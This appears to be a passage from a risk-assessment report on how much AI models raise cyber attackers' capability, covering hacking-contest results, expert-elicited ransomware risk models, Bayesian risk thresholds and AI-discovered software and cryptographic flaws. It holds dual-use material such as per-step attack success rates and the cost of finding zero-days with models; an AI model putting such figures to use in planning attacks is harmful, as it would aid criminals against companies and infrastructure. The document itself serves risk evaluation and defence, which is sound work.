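CAI's results in a contest on industrial control systems again showed that an early lead can be misleading. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025), written by CAI's makers, reports that CAI trailed the leading team by 4,400 points after two hours, led by 1,600 after eight, and finished in the top ten. A ranking taken at hour eight would have overstated CAI's ability to sustain its performance, which is the ability that matters most for higher OC levels.

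A rank also depends on who else entered. In March 2026, the Israeli company Tenzai said its agent had beaten 99% of 125,000 people across six contests for $5,000, according to OODA Loop's *This startup's AI beat 99% of humans in six elite hacking competitions*. That budget falls within OC2. But the remaining 1% could include 1,250 people who matched or outperformed the agent, more than enough to form a ten-person OC3 team.

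By 2026, it was also hard to define a human team. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning team at the Insomni'hack contest used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges. The other three involved an eight-gigabyte file, a game on a physical console, and deceiving the organizers in person. Macaulay and colleagues argue that contest results no longer reliably show human skill, so evaluators who use contest rankings as a human baseline need to know which teams used AI.

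Hack The Box, a security training company, compared teams with and without AI agents in its NeuroGrid contest. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 73.3% of the 120 teams with agents completed a challenge, compared with 46% of the 958 without. The 27-point gap has a margin of error of about 9 points, so it isn't due to chance. But the teams chose for themselves whether to use AI, so the gap may partly reflect other differences between the two groups. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that in another Hack The Box contest in 2026, 17 of the top 25 teams used agents, while weaker teams mostly didn't.

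NeuroGrid's results also seem to contradict RAND's tentative evidence that novices gain most. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports large gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones. One possible reason is that NeuroGrid teams had to direct agents, whereas RAND's participants only had to chat with an AI. Task difficulty matters too. Hack The Box's *Stop hiring like it's 2025* reports that the AI teams' advantage peaked at 3.89 times on medium challenges. People can often solve easy tasks without help and may fail the hardest even with AI. An uplift trial therefore needs tasks slightly harder than its participants can do unaided, and RAND's harder chains were too hard for that.

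### The levels that human trials can reach

Trials with novices bear on whether AI can raise an OC1 attacker to OC2. RAND's participants had eight hours, at most a third of the labor in an OC1 operation and about 4% to 7% of the labor in an OC2 operation. Someone who fails in eight hours might succeed in three weeks, especially if they get better at using the model. A more useful trial would give novices current agents and several weeks, and let them find their own way into the target.

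Smaller studies can't fill this gap. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity* (2026) followed a single novice for almost a year and compared the novice's results with those of 29 earlier contestants. This is a good way to learn where a beginner gets stuck, but one person is too small a sample to estimate uplift.

To test whether AI raises an attacker from OC2 to OC3, a trial should compare one professional using AI with a ten-person team using the tools of 2024, both attacking the same defended target. No public trial appears to have done this. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested professionals on the defending side and found that Microsoft's agent let analysts identify up to 6.5 times as many genuine phishing emails per minute. But sorting emails is a short task that an analyst repeats many times, so each participant provides far more data than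 in a trial of attack chains, where each chain provides only one success or failure.

No public trial has tested teams working for months, and the cost helps explain why. A trial that gave AI to 20 teams of ten professionals and withheld it from 20 others for three to six months would cost between $13 million and $25 million in wages alone, at $66 an hour. If AI raised the success rate from 20% to 60%, the trial would detect the difference only about four times in five. On AISI's trend, the time horizon of the best models would grow by a factor of about 2.4 during a six-month trial, so the results would be out of date when they appeared. Claims about uplift at OC3 and above therefore rest largely on expert judgment.

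## Estimating uplift at each level with expert-built risk models

Nobody can check an expert's claim that a new AI model makes a ten-person gang three times as dangerous, but smaller questions are easier to argue about. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimated how many such gangs there are, how often each one attacks, how likely it is to get through each step and how much damage a successful attack does. They asked experts how those figures would change if the gang had an AI model that could solve a particular benchmark task. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, led the study, which covers attackers from OC1 to OC5.

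The study grew out of a pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), which noted that no cyber benchmark tied its scores to concrete threats such as autonomous ransomware. The pilot relied on experts and cited as a precedent the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which uses them to estimate the risks of power plants. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the general procedure in six steps, from choosing scenarios to combining the estimates.

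### Nine scenarios

Murray and colleagues combined types of attacker, target and attack, then kept the combinations that were common, realistic and likely to benefit from AI. The table's last column shows how October 2025 AI changed the estimated yearly harm, compared with no AI.

| Attacker | Target | Attack | Change in yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Small companies and regional banks | Phishing, then redirecting an invoice payment | Up, by the most |
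| OC2 | Organizations with sensitive data | Buying stolen passwords, then threatening to publish data | Up |
| OC2 | Small and medium companies | Phishing for passwords to sell to other criminals | Up |
| OC3 | Banks, retailers and telecom companies | Flooding a service with traffic | Up |
| OC3 | Small and medium companies | Ransomware, through a flaw in a web application | Up |
| OC3 | Large companies | Ransomware, through a flaw in a web application | Down |
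| OC4 | A regional electric utility | Sabotage of control systems | Up |
| OC4 | A large multi-state electric utility | Sabotage of control systems | Up |
| OC5 | A major weapons and aerospace contractor | Espionage, with malware that keeps rewriting itself | Down |

These models take the attacker's OC grade as a fixed input. Murray and colleagues define an OC3 actor as one that carries out operations up to OC3, so an attacker can't move up a grade within a scenario. If AI let a gang run an OC4 operation, the models could show the gain only as more attempts, more successes or more damage. The study therefore estimates how AI changes the harm done by attackers of each grade. This is useful evidence for a statement about attackers' capability level, but isn't itself such a statement.

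### The formula and its baseline

Each scenario multiplies four factors:

yearly harm = A × N × P × H

Here A is the number of actors, N is the number of attempts each makes per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds and H is the harm per success in dollars. P is itself a product of the probabilities of the steps:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as initial access and lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others). Murray and colleagues included a tactic only if failing at it would stop the attack. Each probability assumes that the previous step succeeded, so a low probability at any step limits the probability that the whole attack succeeds. The models leave out partial successes and alternative routes. If an attack uses a tactic several times, the experts have to estimate one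 probability that covers every use.

In the baseline, AI can't solve even the easiest benchmark tasks. Most of the baseline data come from before attackers widely used AI, which fits the reading of OC3 as ten professionals with the tools of 2024.

For OC3 ransomware attacks on small and medium companies, the baseline is 10 gangs making 200 attempts each, with a 6.4% success rate and about $0.8 million in harm per success, for a total of about $102 million a year. Murray and colleagues estimated the number of gangs from a chain of rough assumptions. They assumed that about 700 affiliates (criminals who use ransomware supplied by others) were active, and that 200 of these were ten-person gangs. They then assumed that 40% of those gangs targeted companies of this size, that 40% of these both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of that group got in through a software flaw. Their plausible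 range is 1 to 40 gangs.

The number of attempts is no more certain. Estimates were 150 a year based on a gang's working hours, 350 based on known successes, and 400 based on the income needed to keep a gang motivated. Murray and colleagues chose 200. The two higher estimates assume that about 10% of attempts succeed, but multiplying the probabilities for each step in the study gives 6.4%. At that rate, the known successes would imply about 550 attempts a year.

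Extending the gangs' estimated ransom income to all affiliates gives about $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million that victims worldwide paid in 2024. This supports the estimated total but doesn't confirm the separate factors, because twice as many attempts with half the success rate would give the same income.

### One pass through the calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. They describe a three-step attack before and after the attackers get an AI model.

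| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 20 | 25 | 1.25 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Getting in | 50% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Spreading through the network | 40% | 50% | 1.25 |
| Locking the files | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Success of the whole attack | 10% | 15% | 1.5 |
| Harm per success | $500,000 | $550,000 | 1.1 |
| Yearly harm | $100 million | $247.5 million | 2.5 |

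Yearly harm grows two and a half times, even though no figure an expert would supply rises by more than a quarter. Murray and colleagues call the growth in total attempts "volume uplift" and the growth in the success rate "efficacy uplift", and here both are 1.5. The dollar total combines volume uplift, which supports a cost and volume claim, with efficacy uplift, which is closer to showing that an attacker can do something new.

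Experts give ranges instead of single numbers, so the study combines their answers with a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of yearly harm. Each run uses only one expert because an expert's estimates may be related. For example, someone who expects many new gangs may also expect many more attempts.

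The mean of such a distribution can depend heavily on one expert's estimate. If eight experts estimated $247.5 million and a ninth estimated $1.6 billion, the mean would be about $398 million, 61% above the figure that eight of the nine gave.

### Human and simulated experts

The benchmarks were Cybench, which uses capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws from bug bounty programs. Murray and colleagues ranked each benchmark's tasks by difficulty. They then asked experts to estimate the value of each factor if attackers had an AI that could solve a given task and all the easier ones. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range.

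This is demanding work. The ransomware scenario had ten factors to estimate at five levels of task difficulty, so each expert had to answer 50 questions and then revise the answers after an online discussion. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Their estimates covered only OC3 ransomware attacks on small and medium companies.

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate experts. They gave it five professional profiles, such as a malware analyst and a network defender, and a human expert reviewed its answers for implausible values. They also ran it on the ransomware scenario to compare its answers with those of the nine people.

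The simulated experts' probabilities differed from the human experts' by no more than 6% on average and 15% at most. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the total increase in harm was larger, sometimes by a factor of ten or more.

Similar probabilities led to very different totals partly because each total is a product of several estimates. If the simulated figures for gangs, attempts and harm were each 70% lower, their product would be 97% lower. The human distribution was also more lopsided, with a few very high values pulling up the mean.

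The close agreement on probabilities is weaker support for the simulated experts than it looks. Both groups started from the same baseline, and a probability that starts at 70% can't rise by more than 30 points. The number of gangs has no such limit, and the human experts disagreed with each other most about it. There are no known true values to check either group's answers against, so the human estimates aren't necessarily better.

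The experts' reasons may be more useful than their numbers. Some argued that AI couldn't remove the main barrier to joining the ransomware business, which is getting established criminals to accept you. The ransomware group LockBit, for example, had asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work without an affiliation, using old ransomware code. Experts also found it hard to say what a coding or cryptography task implied about negotiating a ransom. An evaluator could investigate each of these disagreements separately, which wouldn't be possible if the experts had given only a total.

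### What the estimates say about attacker levels

The AI of October 2025 raised estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most for OC1 phishing. The estimates were higher still for an AI able to solve all the benchmark tasks. Murray and colleagues found no clear relationship between an attacker's level and the size of the uplift, and none of the four factors was the main driver across scenarios.

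The design could easily have missed a relationship between attacker level and uplift. OC1 and OC5 have one scenario each, and the target and type of attack change along with the attacker. A large uplift for OC1 phishing may therefore be due more to the phishing than to the attackers being amateurs. If the simulated experts underestimate quantities in general, they will understate uplift most in scenarios where AI mainly increases the number of attacks.

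Murray and colleagues think two effects together explain the apparent fall in OC5 espionage. The simulated experts thought that the AI of the time would mislead or slow down such skilled attackers, so they slightly lowered several factors. These small reductions compound because the factors are multiplied, so if each of the four fell by 10%, yearly harm would fall by 34%.

The other explanation comes from the way the simulated experts gave their ranges. The study calculates the mean of a quantity from its lowest value a, most likely value m and highest value b:

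mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose the baseline has a most likely value of 10 and limits of 1 and 40, which gives a mean of 13.5. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely value at 10 but narrows the limits to 5 and 15, the mean drops to 10. Harm would then fall by about a quarter even though the expert expected no change. The same two effects explain the fall for ransomware against large companies. Neither result is good evidence that AI makes attackers weaker.

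Two pairs of scenarios tested whether AI would lead attackers to pursue larger targets. In the OC3 ransomware pair, the number of gangs attacking small companies grew, while the number attacking large ones barely changed. In the OC4 sabotage pair, the number of attackers grew more for large utilities than for small ones, but the number of successful attacks grew less. This is weak evidence of a move to larger targets at OC4 and almost none at OC3.

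The table shows the simulated experts' most likely values for OC3 ransomware against small and medium companies. The rows for the whole attack, the harm per success and the yearly harm come from multiplying and adding those values, the same method that produces the $102 million baseline.

| Factor | No AI | AI of October 2025 | AI that solves all the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
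| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Initial access | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Whole attack, including five other steps | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Harm per success | $0.8 million | $0.9 million | $0.9 million |
| Yearly harm | $102 million | About $260 million | About $590 million |

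The success rate for running malicious code falls slightly in the last column, although the stronger AI can do everything the weaker one can. Murray and colleagues found that simulated experts sometimes gave lower estimates for harder tasks.

The totals are far less certain than the table suggests. For the AI of October 2025, the full simulation gives a 90% range of $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, a 200-fold difference. The distribution peaks at about $103 million, nearly the same as the baseline, because the peak of a lopsided distribution can be far below its mean. The same expert answers can therefore show almost no effect when summarized by the peak, or a rise of two and a half times when summarized by the mean. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and suggest using the results only to compare risks and set priorities. Given what happened with OC5,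 even the direction of a change needs checking.

The estimates are probably pushed up by the assumptions that defenders don't respond to the new attacks and that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI. The access assumption becomes more realistic with time as open-weight models catch up to the capabilities of earlier closed models. AISI found that the best open-weight model in June 2026 trailed the leading closed models by only four to seven months on cyber tasks.

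These models are worst at handling attacks that are entirely new for a given level. If no amateur currently attacks uranium-processing plants, for example, the baseline is zero and no ratio can express the uplift. Yet an amateur becoming able to carry out such an attack would be the clearest sign that AI had moved an attacker up the OC scale.

### Now that models have passed the benchmarks

The level that the study treats as current was already modest in 2025. For Cybench, it corresponds to a task that the fastest human team solved in 43 minutes. For BountyBench, the best agent with published results had found five flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. Murray and colleagues represented this result as an AI that could solve the 14 easiest tasks. The AI in the risk model was therefore better at easy tasks than the real agent and worse at hard ones. The BountyBench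 results also left out newer models.

Claude Mythos Preview got a perfect score on Cybench in April 2026, which roughly matches the future result the study had treated as hypothetical. A Cybench score can't show that a model would also solve every BountyBench task, but recent models would likely solve most of them, given that GPT-6 Astra found zero-days in OpenAI's tests.

The expert answers still apply as AI improves, because each one estimates the success rate if an AI can solve a given task. The relevant column is now the one for an AI that solves every task. It implies that successful attacks in the ransomware scenario rise from 128 a year to about 620, which someone could in principle compare with records of real incidents. Guru and colleagues mapped real AI-enabled attacks onto the same MITRE catalog. Their mapping could help check whether attackers use AI for the steps where the experts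 expected it to help, but it wouldn't show how often those steps succeed.

But the scale can't distinguish between models that solve all the tasks. The experts were judging an AI that could only just complete the hardest task, and today's best models can do much more. Their estimates are therefore more likely to be too low for these models than for the AI they were judging, though they could still be too high if attackers don't adopt the models or defenders improve.

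SaferAI's researchers have acknowledged much of this. In the discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a LessWrong post, one participant doubted that Mythos Preview's benchmark scores indicate much about its potential impact. The project team agreed in a reply that relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation, and said it was adding cyber ranges and analysis of test transcripts. Ranges should fit steps such as lateral movement much better than cryptography puzzles do.

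If researchers replace the benchmarks, they have to ask the experts again, which takes weeks or months. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes Stanford's 2026 AI Index as saying that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." An expert study tied to one benchmark could therefore be out of date almost as soon as it is published. If researchers asked about abilities instead, such as completing a 20-hour attack without help, they could reuse the answers when a new test replaces an old one.

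### Thresholds built on Bayesian networks

Murray and colleagues estimate harm but don't say how much would be too much. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) take up that question in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a white paper from UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. They criticize AI companies' cyber thresholds for using vague words such as "meaningful" and for treating risk as yes-or-no. They propose thresholds based on probability, calculated with a Bayesian network.

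A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables in which evidence about one changes the probabilities of the others. SaferAI's models are simple Bayesian networks designed mainly to calculate a total. Jackson and colleagues want networks that people keep updating as test results and incident reports arrive. The final variable would give the probabilities of low, medium, high and intolerable risk.

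An invented example shows how an update works. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has expert-level skill at attacking networks. A model with that skill would finish a certain cyber range 60% of the time, and a model without it 10% of the time. The model finishes the range. The chance that it has the skill is now:

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 60%

Suppose also that a lone professional using the model would succeed in a larger operation 30% of the time if the model has the skill and 5% of the time if it doesn't. The range result then raises the professional's estimated chance of success from 10% to 20%. If the threshold is 15%, the model has crossed it.

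The calculation is easy, but the probabilities it uses (60%, 10%, 30% and 5%) are hard to obtain. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that no standard method yet exists for deriving them from evaluation results. Murray and colleagues ask experts to estimate them, and those judgments are uncertain.

Jackson and colleagues illustrate their proposal with phishing. Their example network links variables such as the quality of an AI's writing and the strength of email filters to the chance that an employee opens a malicious message. Real data exist for some of these variables. In one experiment they cite, automated, personalized phishing got 54% of recipients to click, about the same as messages written by human experts and far more than the 12% for ordinary phishing. The same research found that an AI model detected 97.25% of phishing messages. If a filter that good protected everyone and worked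 equally well on the personalized messages, only about 1.5% of them would get through and be clicked. SaferAI's models leave out this kind of improvement in defense.

The phishing network is only an illustration and has no tested threshold. The white paper's sample threshold for attackers' methods also includes a "rapid or dramatic shift in the threat landscape", which is hardly more precise than the wording the paper criticizes. Jackson and colleagues concede that the sample keeps some of the same weaknesses. They suggest several ways to test a finished network, including checking whether it would have predicted incidents from the data available before they happened.

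The Frontier Model Forum calls clear cyber thresholds "inherently difficult" because the security landscape keeps changing. A network that analysts can update is a sensible response only if someone keeps supplying new evidence and revising its structure.

Neither SaferAI's models nor the Berkeley proposal gives its results as an OC grade. To support a claim about OC level, a network's final variable would have to be something like the probability that a lone professional using the AI model completes an operation that took an OC3 team in 2024. Someone would also have to set a threshold for that probability. With a probability of 20%, the professional would count as OC3 if the threshold were 10% but remain at OC2 if it were 50%.

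## Checking the estimate against vulnerabilities found in real software

Test scores and expert estimates both depend on tasks that someone chose, so flaws that AI models find in real software provide a partly independent check. Nobody planted these flaws, so a model can't succeed just by spotting an evaluator's deliberate mistake. The software's maintainers can also confirm or reject each report. Finding zero-days used to be a sign of a well-resourced attacker, and RAND plans for attackers with large numbers of zero-days only at SL4.

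### The main discovery records

The first records of AI systems finding flaws in real software were small. Google's agent Big Sleep found its first previously unknown flaw, in the SQLite database, in 2024. In August 2025, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Autonomous systems searched 54 million lines of code for planted flaws and also came across real ones. OpenAI introduced Aardvark, an agent similar to Big Sleep, in October 2025.

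Anthropic's program is far larger. In April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they can find flaws in their own software. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and tracks the results on a public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). In the table, the Mozilla and Cloudflare figures come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), and the partners' total from The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

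| Record | Flaws found | Who confirmed them | Human help | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA's final, August 2025 | 54 planted, 18 real | DARPA, for the planted flaws | None during the search | About $152 per task |
| Big Sleep, August 2025 | 20 | Google | An expert checked each report | None |
| Aardvark, October 2025 | 10 with public identifiers | Not broken down | People review the proposed fixes | None |
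| Mozilla, in Firefox 150 | 271 | Mozilla, which fixed them all | Mozilla's staff | None |
| Cloudflare, by May 2026 | 2,000, of which 400 were high or critical severity | Cloudflare | Cloudflare's staff | None |
| Anthropic's open-source search, to November 2, 2026 | 37,966 candidates, 5,087 reported | Outside firms, for a sixth of the candidates | Six firms review findings | None for the whole search |
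| Glasswing partners, April to July 2026 | At least 129,000 | The partners | Partners' staff | None |

These counts measure different things. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude reports, before anyone has checked it. Mozilla's 271 are flaws its engineers considered worth fixing. The 129,000 comes from a survey of some of the Glasswing partners. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times as high, but outsiders can't check either figure.

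### What reviewers and maintainers confirmed

By November 2, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of Anthropic's candidates and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. The confirmed total includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic gives priority to the flaws that look most serious, so the rate may not hold for the 31,590 unreviewed candidates.

Reviewers often rate flaws as less severe than the model does. Of 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical by May, reviewers confirmed 1,587 as real but only 1,094 (62%) as high or critical. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two severity categories, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. An analyst relying on the model's ratings would count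 about 1.8 times as many serious flaws as the maintainers do.

According to Garrity, five findings from Mythos Preview in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, came down to one vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false alarms. In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans projects whose maintainers sign up. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that curl's maintainers decided 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. They had therefore confirmed six of the 25 reports they had assessed. That is far below 94.2%, partly because Anthropic's reviewers, unlike curl's maintainers, count a real bug as valid even if it falls outside the project's security concerns.

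Other maintainers have been more positive. Cloudflare's team considers the model's false-positive rate better than that of human testers. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that maintainers used to receive mostly worthless AI reports and now receive high-quality ones. But good reports also take time to handle, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. By November, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 reported flaws, or 12%. The rate is probably low mostly because maintainers are short of people, so it is weak evidence against the flaws themselves.

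VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, draws a harsher conclusion. It counts only 442 public CVEs that it can attribute to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026, and cites 217 fixes from Anthropic's detailed ledger. The dashboard's total of 629 patches is higher because Anthropic publishes the ledger's details only gradually. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that flaws which partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products never appear in the public record. The public count therefore understates what the model found, but readers have to trust the companies for the much larger private count.

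It is also unclear how much of the record is specific to Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, denies that the model is better than others at finding flaws and criticizes Anthropic for withholding the details. VulnCheck notes that the security company AISLE discovered and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, a common encryption library, well before Anthropic reported it. If weaker models can find many of the same flaws, Anthropic's lead is smaller, but more attackers can find them.

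### Converting discoveries into money, hours and levels

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it reported running the model about 1,000 times on OpenBSD, an operating system with a strong reputation for security, for less than $20,000 in total. The model found a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other problems. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

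The $50 figure would put the discovery within OC1's budget. The whole search cost close to $20,000, which exceeds OC2's $10,000 ceiling but is well within OC3's. An attacker who would accept any of the findings would pay about $500 for each, if "several dozen" means 40.

Having a professional spend four hours checking each of the 40 findings, at $66 an hour, would add $10,560, for a total of about $30,600. If 90% of the findings are real, each real flaw costs about $850, and if half of those are serious, each serious flaw costs about $1,700. An OC2 attacker could afford a smaller search at these prices, but an amateur probably couldn't check the findings.

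Converting flaws into labor is less certain, because nobody has published how long people would have needed to find the same flaws. If each of Mozilla's 271 flaws would have taken an expert 40 hours, the total is 10,840 hours, more than a full OC3 team's labor. At eight hours each, the total is 2,168 hours, less than half of the smallest OC3 estimate. Comparing speeds avoids guessing at hours per flaw, and several Glasswing partners told Anthropic that they now find bugs more than ten times as fast. For finding bugs specifically, one researcher with the model may therefore match ten without it.

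But an attacker doesn't need 271 flaws in one browser. If an OC3 operation needs three new flaws and each would take an expert 200 hours to find, the search takes 600 hours, or 6% to 13% of the team's labor. A model that found all three without human labor would save at most that much.

Market prices can lead analysts to overstate what the discovery records show, because those prices are for reliable, working attacks that nobody else knows about. Most of the flaws in the records are worth far less, and many would have no buyer. RAND's example values an attack on Chrome at $500,000, and in 2024 the exploit broker Crowdfense offered up to $3 million for one. OC3's whole budget would buy two at the lower price and none at the higher. An OC3 group could have dozens if a model could produce them for $20,000 each, but market prices would fall if models made such attacks common.

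The records support a claim of uplift in only one component of attacker capability, vulnerability discovery. A skilled attacker with tens of thousands of dollars and a strong 2026 model without safeguards can find many unknown flaws in open-source software. In 2024, an attacker with that many zero-days would have looked like an OC4 institution. Today, finding them requires only a good model and enough skill to check its work, so the number of zero-days is no longer a reliable sign that an attacker has the other OC4 resources.

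### What a discovery leaves out

A discovered flaw may be very hard to exploit. In Anthropic's exploit test on Firefox crashes, Mythos Preview exploited only four different bugs. But it also found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that runs on billions of devices, and built a working attack that lets someone forge the certificates websites use to prove their identity.

Even the wolfSSL attack is only one part of a criminal operation. A criminal who used it to forge a bank's certificate would still have to bring victims to the fake site, collect their money and avoid arrest. By VulnCheck's count, attackers have exploited only two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic. That is weak evidence that such flaws are useless to attackers, because Anthropic normally withholds the details until a fix is available. Flaws that criminals find with their own models would not appear on VulnCheck's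 list.

Open-source code is also unusually easy to study. A model can read every line, run any number of copies of the software and crash them thousands of times without alerting anyone. An outsider has none of these advantages against a company's private login system. Partners found 129,000 flaws, but they were searching their own code with their own engineers, so their results are more relevant to an insider, or to a thief who has already copied the source code, than to an attacker starting from outside.

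Totals also leave out failed searches. By May, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and by November it had reported flaws in 680. Some of the others may have findings still awaiting review, and in some the model may have found nothing after long, expensive searches. Without the number of searches and their cost, a reader can't calculate the chance of success against a particular target. DARPA's planted flaws are more useful here. Its finalists found 86% of them, a rate that can't be calculated for real software because nobody knows how many flaws remain.

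Discovery records are also months behind the models because researchers, by convention, give maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to shorten this period from January 2027 to 30 days for serious flaws, which would make the records more current.

### Cryptography and the OC5 criterion

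RAND's OC5 definition requires expertise "years ahead of the (public) state of the art". Ordinary cyber tests can't measure this, because an evaluator can't write a task whose solution nobody knows. Cryptography research comes closer to testing it, because much of that research is a search for faster ways to solve mathematical problems that everyone else believes would take an attacker too much computation.

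Mythos Preview produced two such results by July 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. It also describes a better attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. HAWK was a candidate for a US government standard, so cryptographers were already looking for weaknesses in it. The HAWK research took the model about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. Neither result affected systems in use.

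The December findings do affect systems in use. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in cryptographic methods that the internet relies on for security. These flaws are mathematical, and the US government's new post-quantum standards don't share them. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid.

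The companies haven't said which algorithms are affected. The US National Security Agency (NSA) refers only to "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in Tsai, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, 2026). Valsorda (*What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, 2026) infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure a large share of internet connections, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers believed. He relies mainly on the list of algorithms that the NSA wants organizations to inventory, which he reads as a warning about those curves. The guidance still allows a larger curve and RSA, an older method, for some purposes, which fits his reading. Hurst (*Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, 2026) is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already specified those two options, so the new advice might look the same without a new attack.

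A weakness also isn't yet a practical attack. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the AI companies haven't cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. Their progress alarmed the NSA, and the Trump administration asked the companies to pause the work. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal it.

Whether this expertise is "years ahead" depends on the comparison. A fixed 2024 baseline doesn't work for this criterion, because anything new in late 2026 would automatically count as two years ahead. It is better to compare against how long other researchers would have needed, though this usually becomes clear only much later. For example, IBM's cryptographers knew about a technique called differential cryptanalysis by 1974, but academics didn't publish it until 1990. The December findings may well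 be years ahead of what people would have discovered without AI. Their lead over other AI developers is probably much shorter, because two companies independently found weaknesses within months.

If the findings meet the criterion, an AI model can contribute the rarest kind of technical knowledge in at least one field. An analyst could then no longer assume that a model's expertise stops at OC4, and a company aiming for SL5 would have to plan for attacks that no published research describes. But the companies behind the findings are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't tell how much their researchers contributed. The findings therefore don't yet support a claim that the models could do this work alone.

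Using the model wouldn't by itself make someone an OC5 attacker, because an OC5 operation also has a leading state's staff, money and long-established access. Breaking a message's encryption is useful only to someone who has intercepted the message, and an intelligence agency may have stored years of such traffic, while an amateur has none. If the attack also needs more than $10 million in computing, only an OC5 budget would cover it. Unlike cheap software flaws, these weaknesses could therefore help the strongest attackers much more than weak ones. They were also found by unreleased models, so they shouldn't raise an estimate for a model the public can use.

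### When discoveries should change an estimate

Vulnerabilities that a model finds in real software should raise the estimate of its capability when they show an ability that the tests were too easy to measure. Cybench, for example, was too easy to distinguish Claude Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview. But Mozilla found 271 flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but extra effort is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The result should therefore raise the estimate of Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws, but not the estimate of its ability to stay hidden in a network, about which it provides no evidence.

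An estimate should fall when a search of real software finds less than test scores would lead an analyst to expect. Anthropic reports that models now find over 85% of the flaws in CyberGym, up from under 20% at the start of 2025. The 34 OSS Scanner reports on curl had produced six confirmed flaws by November, all of low severity, although an analyst might have expected from the CyberGym score that a model would quickly find a serious flaw in almost any program. Curl may have few serious flaws left because many people have already examined it, but that doesn't help an attacker who needs one. The estimate should therefore fall for attacks that depend on a new flaw in curl or similarly well-studied code, but not for attacks on programs that nobody has searched, where a lack of reported flaws is no evidence about the model.

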